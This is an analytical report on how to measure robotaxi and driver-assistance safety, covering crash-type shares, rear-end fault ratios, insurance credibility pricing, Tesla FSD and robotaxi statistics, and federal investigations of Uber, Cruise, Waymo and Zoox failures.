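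Comparing the shares of different crash types can't show which cars crash less often. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them involving only one vehicle. Over the same distance, one self-driving fleet has 40 crashes, 4 of them single-vehicle, and another has 400, 40 of them single-vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes make up 10% of each fleet's total, half the human share, but the first fleet has a fifth as many of them as human drivers and the second has twice as many.

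Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the companies' crash descriptions and assign each crash one of the types used in federal crash records. Jang compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes reported to the police, and repeated the comparison with five tests of whether a crash was serious enough to count. One version also gave more weight to human drivers' crashes in conditions like those in which robotaxis drive.

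Serious collisions while reversing seemed about ten times as common among automated cars as among human drivers when any tow made a crash count as serious, but none remained when only a tow of the other party's vehicle counted. The difference arose because the companies routinely towed their own cars.

Two differences held in every version. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle, such as hitting a pole or leaving the road, was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers. For turn-across-path crashes, in which one vehicle typically turns left in front of oncoming traffic, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

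The result for single-vehicle crashes is more reliable. The companies also report what their car hit in a separate field, which Jang used to check the model's output. The model found all 59 single-vehicle crashes identified by that field but wrongly labeled some other crashes as single-vehicle. Correcting for this makes the share of single-vehicle crashes even lower. Teoh and colleagues, who did have Waymo's mileage, found that its cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes overall. Single-vehicle crashes must therefore make up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

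Jang couldn't check the turn-across-path crashes in the same way, because the form doesn't record which way the vehicles were heading. The model would have to miss more than half of these crashes to account for the whole difference. Jang also used a count that doesn't depend on the model, of every crash with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. These still made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human crashes in most comparisons, but the robotaxi share was 24% higher than the human share when Jang adjusted the human crashes to match robotaxi driving conditions. Even if the difference is real, it might come from careful turning or from routes with few difficult left turns.

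The model is least reliable at identifying which vehicle hit the other. It identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. It was instructed to ignore blame and consider only how the vehicles touched, but it still seems to have followed the companies' wording. Relying on it would have lowered the share of crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang therefore used the form's contact fields to study rear-end crashes. The companies fill in those fields too, but a record of front-bumper damage is harder to slant in their favour than a written account.

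### Rear-end crashes and fault

Every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars among human drivers is 1. For automated cars in fairly serious crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.23. These cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but there were so few crashes that the range was 0 to 0.45.

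The method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times others hit a car as a substitute for its mileage. It assumes that the more a car drives in traffic, the more often someone will run into it. That assumption fails if the way the car drives makes others more likely to hit it. Suppose a fleet runs into other vehicles as often as human drivers do, but brakes so abruptly that others run into it eight times as often. Its ratio would be 0.125, almost the same as Jang's, though it would be much more dangerous to drive behind.

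Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can distinguish these explanations in its case. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes the true figure could be anywhere from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's low ratio therefore comes from rarely hitting others. Researchers can't draw that conclusion about companies that don't publish their mileage.

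In a front-to-rear crash, the driver behind is usually legally at fault, because drivers should leave enough room to stop. But the driver in front can still help cause the crash. Teoh and colleagues judged 53 such crashes involving automated cars, with or without a supervisor, to be possibly serious enough for a police report. The automated car was the striking vehicle in about 3 of them but probably the main contributor in about 7, so in at least 4 it probably contributed most without being the striking vehicle.

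Understanding AI describes a crash in Phoenix in May 2025 in which a Waymo braked for a cat. Several cars then ran into the Waymo and each other, and an airbag deployed. An insurer might well blame the drivers behind, even if a car that noticed the cat sooner could have stopped more gently. The Swiss Re comparison would probably leave out a crash like this, and in Jang's ratio it would make the automated car look better. It would count against Waymo only in a crash rate that ignores fault.

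Some older evidence suggests that automated cars were once more prone to being hit from behind. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) studied human-supervised test cars in California between 2014 and early 2020. Other vehicles hit them from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for human drivers. Both figures include very minor contact. Location explains part of the gap, since the human rate was 7.6 in business and industrial districts.

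Most of the remaining gap came from crashes in which the test car had already stopped. These happened 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business and industrial districts. While the cars were moving, their rate wasn't significantly higher than that of human drivers in urban or business areas. Goodall concludes that where and when the cars stopped probably mattered more than how hard they braked. But a car that brakes hard, stops and gets hit a second later would count as stopped, so these figures can't rule out abrupt braking as a cause.

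Jang's newer data have a similar limitation. Automated cars were stationary in 52% of their serious rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is some evidence against the idea that robotaxis get hit because they stop in unexpected places. It is weaker evidence against abrupt braking as a cause, because a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

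Understanding AI's review of 45 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-February and mid-August 2025 is more helpful. Other vehicles hit a stationary Waymo from behind in 19 of them and a moving one in 7. In 5 of those 7, the Waymo was going less than 3 mph near a junction. Apart from the crash involving the cat, few of these seem to have been caused by sudden braking at speed. But the descriptions come from Waymo and may leave out hard braking.

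### Pricing a new city

Insurers have to set a price for a robotaxi fleet before it has driven far in a new city. They usually combine a city's own record with the average for all cities, and trust the city's record more as the fleet drives further there. Actuaries call this credibility. In the formula that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies to Waymo, the weight on a city's own record is

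Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is large when crash rates vary a lot within each city and small when the cities differ greatly from each other. The city's estimated crash rate is Z times its own rate plus (1 − Z) times the average.

Jang, who also wrote this paper, used 648 reported Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. Waymo averaged 5.59 reported crashes per million miles, and the results imply a K of about 56 million miles.

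| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |

Phoenix's crash rate was 48% below the average, but the formula credits it with only 22%. A new city would get much less credit. If the fleet drove 5 million miles there with half the average crash rate, that record would have a weight of 8%, and the estimate would fall only from 5.59 to 5.36.

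That seems very cautious, since chance alone would make Phoenix's rate uncertain by only about 17% either way. K is large because crash rates within each city varied more between software versions and calendar quarters than chance would explain. But K also depends on how much crash rates differ between cities, which is hard to estimate from only four.

The crash counts also include minor collisions. Austin's crash rate was 3.5 times Phoenix's, but the two cities had almost the same rate of injury crashes in Waymo's own comparison. An insurer would need to repeat the calculation with claims, which are much rarer than reported crashes.

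To forecast crashes in a city with no record, Jang tried giving more weight to similar cities. In a model based on roads, population and past fatal crashes, Boston was most similar to San Francisco, and Denver to Austin. The forecast for Boston was 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of 0.14 to 8.3. Miami's range was wider, from 0.05 to 11.3, and an insurer would struggle to set a price from either range.

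The central forecasts also look too low. Boston's is less than half the rate in Phoenix, which has the lowest rate of the four existing cities. This is probably because the forecasting formula omits the effect of the software version. The version in about 99% of the crash records is estimated to multiply the crash rate by about six. Including this effect would raise Boston's forecast to about 7 crashes per million miles, close to San Francisco's actual rate.

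Jang tested the approach by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Applying a single average crash rate to every city did far worse than allowing for differences between them. But using the similarity ratings worked no better than ignoring them. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take data from about twelve cities to find out whether the ratings help, so for now a good record in San Francisco is weak grounds for an insurance discount in Boston.

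## Driver-assistance fleets and small robotaxi fleets

Tesla's cars have covered far more miles than Waymo's, but almost always with a human driver in charge. By February 2026, customers had driven more than 8.2 billion miles using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is about 30 times the driverless distance Waymo had reported by June. These miles show how often people crash while supervising the software, but Tesla's only direct evidence of how often it would crash without them comes from a small robotaxi fleet.

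### What supervised miles measure

Leaving aside crashes that other people cause, a supervised car's crash rate is roughly

crash rate = rate of dangerous software errors × share of those errors the driver fails to correct

Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, one fleet's software makes an error that would cause a crash, and its drivers correct 99.9% of these errors. A second fleet's software makes such an error once every 100,000 miles, and its drivers correct 99%. Both fleets have one crash per 10 million miles, but without drivers the first would crash ten times as often as the second.

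Drivers do prevent some crashes. In a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026), nine former Tesla employees described labelling video from customers' cars. Two said they had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Employees saw only the clips Tesla assigned them, so their accounts can't show how common this is. But Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it compiled for approval in Europe, also attributes its low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over.

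Supervision also creates a danger, because people stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* recounts that Google tested a highway driver-assistance system on its employees in 2013. Google told them to watch the road and installed cameras in the cars to check that they did. One employee fell asleep at about 55 mph, and Google abandoned the project in favour of cars that need no supervision.

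Tesla has evidence that its drivers stay alert when using FSD. On European test drives, 92% of drivers using FSD checked a mirror, window or screen before moving into the lane on their right, compared with 81% of those driving manually. But these were engineering vehicles, and looking around before a planned lane change is easier than noticing an unexpected error. Among Tesla's customers on American highways, the driver-monitoring camera detected a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on as with it off, but this may be because tired drivers use FSD less.

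Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it on easy roads and drive the difficult ones themselves, FSD will have a lower crash rate even if it makes no difference to safety.

### Tesla's safety figures

In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer. After Tesla changed its method in November, it claimed seven times fewer major collisions.

Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. But to calculate its "U.S. average", Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. Many of those crashes set off no airbag, so Tesla counts a wider range of crashes against the human drivers in that average.

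The best independent analysis of the original claim was done for Reuters by Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan. He counted only airbag crashes for both groups and found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, rather than ten times. Two other researchers checked his work. Other flaws remained, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD makes driving three times safer. For example, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack automatic braking. The revised claim still compares airbag crashes with crashes that required a tow, and the same correction would reduce its figure from seven times to a little over two.

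Comparing Teslas with each other avoids most of these problems. Tesla gave the Dutch vehicle authority figures for North America from January to October 2025, after an audit that the authority took part in. The figures compare FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have automatic braking and similar features.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
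|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busy town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

In total, FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, 61% fewer per mile than manual driving. But a larger share of FSD miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer. At the manual rate for each type of road, the same miles would have produced about 752 collisions, so the adjusted reduction is about 49%. Koopman makes a similar correction to the public figures in *New Tesla FSD safety data* and finds that Teslas go 1.8 times as far between major collisions with FSD on as with it off, though he doesn't trust the corrected figure either.

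He has more than a dozen objections, including that drivers probably use FSD on easier miles. In its European submission, Tesla acknowledges that the figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving is, and says they shouldn't be read as causal estimates. But on its website, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that on one type of road, difficult conditions make a crash five times as likely. If 30% of manual miles and 5% of FSD miles are in difficult conditions, FSD will have 45% fewer crashes per mile even if it prevents none. That is nearly all of the 49%. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real shares, but these don't seem extreme for a system that people can switch off when it starts to rain.

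Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while federal rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a failing system and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. The shorter window matters, but it probably can't explain the whole difference between the FSD and manual crash rates. For FSD to reach the manual rate, there would have to be about 370 more collisions in which the system was last on between five and 30 seconds before the crash, almost as many as Tesla counted using its five-second window.

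The most severe crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which, according to Tesla, the damage stopped the car from sending any data. This would also happen in manually driven Teslas, so it would bias comparisons between Teslas less than comparisons with other cars. Tesla's report gives no separate figure for deaths, so Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had to look for them in redacted federal records. Those records show that a system was reported as on, but not that it caused the crash.

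More recent figures may be worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose faster than mileage in 2026. City driving also grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles. At the 2025 rates in the table, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%, so only a larger rise would suggest that something had got worse.

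In the Tesla comparison, people using FSD had about half as many airbag crashes as people driving similar cars on similar types of road. Some of that difference is probably a real benefit of having software and a person share the driving, but the figures aren't enough to tell how much. They also provide no basis for estimating the error rate of the software alone.

### Disengagements and interventions

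How often a human has to step in seems a more direct measure of the software. Companies count disengagements, in which a person takes over from the software, or interventions, which include any correction the person makes. They often divide miles driven by one of these counts, and a rising result looks like progress towards driverless operation.

Estimating crashes from interventions requires working out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Google did this for its California test cars in a 2015 report. According to Skeptic's account of the report, drivers had to take over for safety 69 times in 424,331 miles, or about once every 6,100 miles. Google simulated each event without the driver and estimated that 13 of the 69 would have ended in contact with another object, about one per 33,000 miles.

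The proportion of takeovers that would have ended in a crash varies between companies, so one company's figure can't be applied to another. Suppose one company's drivers take over every 5,000 miles, and a fifth of those takeovers prevent a crash. Another company tells its drivers to wait until they are sure, so they take over every 20,000 miles, and four-fifths of those takeovers prevent a crash. The second company's takeover rate looks four times better, but both companies' cars would crash every 25,000 miles if no one took over. The takeover rate also improves when a company tests on easier streets.

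Even a good simulation depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted and whether the software was about to brake anyway. Interventions are more useful for comparing versions of one company's software on the same routes, with the same instructions to drivers. Tesla displayed miles between interventions on two large screens in its Utah office. A former employee told Reuters that the figure "would go up and down like the stock market", without steady improvement, but gave no numbers.

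### The first robotaxis in Austin

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Boshouwers, in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, relays a calculation by the news site Electrek that the cars had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles up to November, or one per 55,000 miles. Electrek estimated that human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles including unreported ones.

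Nine crashes in 500,000 miles are too few to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over that distance is 4.1 to 17.1 crashes, or between one crash per 122,000 miles and one per 29,000. The mileage is uncertain too. Fortune (2026) puts it at about 700,000 paid miles through November, which would make the rate one crash per 78,000 miles.

The comparison with police records is unfair to Tesla, because companies must report many crashes that an ordinary driver would never report to the police. According to Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, the nine crashes included a collision with an animal, two with stationary objects and one while reversing. One of the nine caused a minor injury. Electrek's human figure also seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Nationally, about one vehicle is involved in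 a police-reported crash for every 300,000 miles driven.

A fairer comparison would count only the incidents that meet IIHS's test, which is whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About 22% of the incidents IIHS judged met it. If the same share applied to Tesla, about two of its nine incidents would count, while human drivers in Austin would be expected to have 1.7 over 500,000 miles. Tesla's crash rate would then look similar to that of human drivers, but with only two crashes, the true rate could be anything from a seventh of the human rate to four times it.

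Tesla can also be compared with Waymo, which reports under the same rules. In Austin, Waymo had about 10 reported crashes per million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, and Tesla's early rate was 18. The 95% range for the ratio of Tesla's rate to Waymo's is from slightly below 1 to about 3.5.

Both comparisons make Tesla's software look safer than it is, because its cars had safety monitors and Waymo's didn't. If the monitors prevented one crash for every crash that happened, the software alone would have crashed twice as often. The monitors may also have caused a few crashes by intervening. Tesla could estimate the monitors' effect by simulating what would have happened without each intervention, as Google did.

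Former employees told Reuters that, before the robotaxis launched, Tesla also filmed the Austin zone for months and trained the software on particular streets and manoeuvres. Customers, by contrast, use FSD almost anywhere, so it is hard to infer either fleet's safety from the other's record.

### Driverless Teslas

By January 2026, the fleet had 14 reported crashes, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune estimated that the fleet had driven 800,000 miles and compared the total with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would mean about four crashes. This comparison has the same flaw. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph), and federal crash reports have no such minimum. The 229,000 also appears to be Tesla's estimate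 for American drivers in general. Tesla calculates it by assuming that other cars have minor and major collisions in the same proportion as its own, not by counting the minor ones.

Tesla began removing the monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, although Reuters still saw some in May. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. The cars without a monitor covered nearly 2 million miles, so they had about 12 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of about 8 to 18. That is twice Waymo's average across its cities but close to Waymo's rate in Austin.

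Reported crashes showed no obvious jump after the monitors were removed. But the software, cities and hours of service also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the monitors' effect.

The data don't establish *Motorhead*'s headline claim that the robotaxis are less safe than humans. If 22% of the 24 driverless crashes were serious enough to involve the police, that would be about five, compared with about seven for human drivers in Austin over the same distance. The true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to 1.7 times it. Some of the injury reports also describe incidents unlike any in police records. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists one from Dallas in which the car drove over a pothole at 29 mph and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

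Short periods can make the fleet look good or bad. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two incidents between mid-June and mid-July. Both began when another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Driverless crashes then rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. The fleet may have been driving more by then, and nobody can tell whether the crash rate rose without monthly mileage.

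Remote drivers complicate the record further. Motorhead found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely, three of them after January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in which the remote operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and another in which the car hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox mentions remote driving.

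These five crashes are weak evidence of how well the software steers, but they do show situations it couldn't handle. The crashes should count in judging the service, because a passenger is exposed to all of it. They can't show how dangerous remote driving is, because a remote drive that goes well produces no crash report.

The newest cars have even less of a record. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes the first crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, two months after it began carrying the public. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved supervised cars in several cities. Most happened at low speed, but a supervised car in Florida collided with another car at 53 mph. There is no separate mileage figure for the Cybercab, so its crash rate can't be calculated. Tesla has also dropped an 11 p.m. curfew in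 Austin and now runs its robotaxis around the clock, so miles from the earlier, mostly daytime service are weaker evidence about the current one.

### Glare, fog and the federal investigation

NHTSA has been investigating since 2024 how FSD behaves when fog, sun glare or similar conditions reduce its cameras' visibility. In May 2026, Carrier Management listed this as one of four active federal investigations of FSD and Autopilot. The investigation then covered at least nine incidents, one of them fatal.

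Investigators can't tell from nine incidents among billions of miles whether FSD crashes more often in fog than people do without knowing how far customers drove with it in fog. But they are looking for a possible defect, and they can check whether the software detected that its view was poor and warned the driver in time.

Miles driven by Tesla's customers provide little evidence of how well a driverless Tesla copes when its cameras are blinded. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, and former employees described a video in which light reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut the system down. In a customer's car, a person can then take the wheel, and any crash more than five seconds later counts as manual driving. A driverless Tesla also relies on cameras alone, but it has to slow down or stop safely by itself.

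### Injuries to test drivers

Crash reports can also miss injuries that happen without a crash. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported that records from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, showed dozens of injuries in 2025 to people testing cars for Waymo and Zoox. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises the findings. The injuries included sprains and whiplash, and the most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors also said the car's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. Injuries at Zoox continued into 2026.

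The federal crash order requires a report only when there is an impact, so a test driver who hurts her neck in a hard stop doesn't appear in the crash data. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes therefore excludes such injuries, and so does the human benchmark, since nobody counts the passengers who are hurt when ordinary drivers brake hard.

The workplace records don't include mileage or hours, and they are incomplete because OSHA requires only some employers to report, and only some injuries. Test drivers also spend whole shifts in cars running unfinished software, so passengers are probably at much lower risk. Still, the records are good evidence that false detections harm people. A company could lower its crash rate by making its cars brake even when an obstacle is unlikely, but the extra braking would injure some of the people inside, and crash reports would not show those injuries.

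### Zoox and the Chinese fleets

According to Axios, Zoox files federal crash reports but, like every operator except Waymo, doesn't share its mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate its crash rate. Even with full mileage, the rate would be imprecise because Zoox's fleet is small. A recall in July 2026, after one of its cars drove into an emergency scene, covered little more than a hundred vehicles.

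In June 2026, two US senators asked NHTSA to close this gap. They proposed that companies report their mileage, fleet size and the types of road they use, as well as incidents without a crash, such as sudden stops (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also objected that only Tesla regularly redacts the details of crashes involving FSD. Since the spring, Tesla has allowed some of its robotaxi reports to appear in full, which is how outsiders learned about the remote drivers.

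The federal order doesn't apply to crashes in China, so the American database has no data on the fleets that Apollo Go and its competitors run there. To fill that gap, researchers would need more than the companies' total rides or miles. They would also need a list of crashes under a stated definition, the share of miles driven without a supervisor, a crash rate for human drivers on the same streets, and a record of stoppages. When at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, most of the problems were not collisions, so a crash rate would have missed them.

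## What investigations of single failures show

Crash rates show how often cars fail. To find out why, investigators reconstruct single failures from video, sensor recordings and company records. Two federal bodies do most of this work in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause of an incident and recommends changes but can't enforce them. NHTSA looks for defects that call for a recall. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company may install before it files the paperwork. A recall of 3,000 cars means 3,000 cars ran the faulty software, though only a few may have malfunctioned.

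### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a supervisor at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 reconstruction, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 metres away. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict her path across the road in time. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

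With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking by one second, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false detections. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. Uber relied on the supervisor to intervene during that second, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

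A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco in October 2023 because its software misclassified the impact as a collision at the side of the car, according to engineers from Exponent, a consulting firm working for Cruise. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after such a collision, which is reasonable when another car has scraped the door but not when someone is underneath. One camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software didn't keep track of them.

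Cruise's first written report to NHTSA about the crash left out the dragging. An omission like this can hide the cause of an injury from everyone who relies on federal crash reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise hadn't shown it the part of the video with the dragging either. Cruise disputed this. The state suspended the company's driverless permits.

Zoox has since reported a related weakness in its own cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare fault in which a stopped Zoox could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox added that if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert its remote staff. Cruise's car had also detected its impact but misjudged what kind it was.

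### Passing stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo explains the fault in its defect filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

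So Cummings was right to suspect a flawed update. The cars had detected the buses and had at least begun to stop. Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible, and the new prediction method may have been better in most situations, but together they made the cars drive illegally. Engineers who tested the prediction model on its own could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo says the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus happened on September 22, and that its own monitoring found it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* gives the same date for an incident in Atlanta, which may be the same one. A media report of the Atlanta incident led the regulator to open an investigation. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone. Waymo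 filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It also refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

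November's update couldn't have prevented this violation, because the car had stopped correctly and a person then gave it false information. The NTSB is still investigating and has added a violation from March 25, according to Austin radio station Talk1370. Koopman had already concluded that the recall "failed to fully address the issue" (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing, adds that the total number isn't public and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

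The fact that most violations came after the fix doesn't prove that the fix did nothing, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the fix is much longer. If there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 25 in the nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by 72%, even as the fleet grew. The lack of citations since March is also weak evidence, since schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone reports it.

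NHTSA could settle the matter better by finding out what caused the later violations. If even one updated car drove past a bus to stop blocking it, the fix was inadequate. If the later violations all came from wrong answers by remote assistants, the fix may have worked as intended, but Waymo would have a second problem that the recall didn't cover.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin's school district counted thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But human drivers also vastly outnumber Waymos. By January, the district had attributed about two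 dozen violations to Waymo. If the total were 4,000, Waymo's cars would be committing violations at a higher rate than human drivers if they made up less than 0.6% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

Violations are also easier to find in some places than others. The bus in the NTSB's report carried cameras that record passing vehicles. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations by Waymo's cars, which could mean that the cars committed fewer violations there or that fewer people were checking.

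### The child in Santa Monica

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the January crash near a Santa Monica school. The nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between that car and the SUV in front. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. These findings, released in March, are preliminary, and the NTSB hasn't yet given a probable cause.

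Waymo's defence concerns what happened after the girl appeared. According to Waymo's account in the Los Angeles Times, its car hit her at under 6 mph, whereas in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's car would have had to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human, which is believable.

Nolte and colleagues' analysis of a nearly identical scene raises a different question: whether the car should have been going more slowly before anyone appeared. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls in proportion to distance. As this car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6², or 253. A car braking just as hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, which was the speed limit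 40 feet earlier, it probably wouldn't have hit her.

The margin is small and the speeds are approximate, so this calculation can't replace the NTSB's findings. But a careful driver might well have chosen 15 mph there, since other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA. William Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymos keep to the speed limit, while many people in school zones don't, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. Riggs may be right about typical drivers, but the car may still have been going too fast for what it couldn't see.

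### Floodwater, smoke and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a creek (Texas Public Radio, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross. On faster roads, however, its software might slow down for such water rather than stop. This was a planning failure that a better sensor wouldn't have corrected.

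Waymo's first remedy, on the same day, was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Restricting the operating domain takes effect immediately but leaves the faulty behaviour in place, so it protects a car only if Waymo predicts the flood correctly.

Zoox's failure two months later came earlier in the chain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid a fire scene that the crew hadn't closed off with cones. An empty Zoox drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it backwards. Zoox traced the problem to software that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Such smoke is the kind of unfamiliar input that monitors in laboratory tests are meant to flag. Zoox updated its cars in July and said it had found no similar events.

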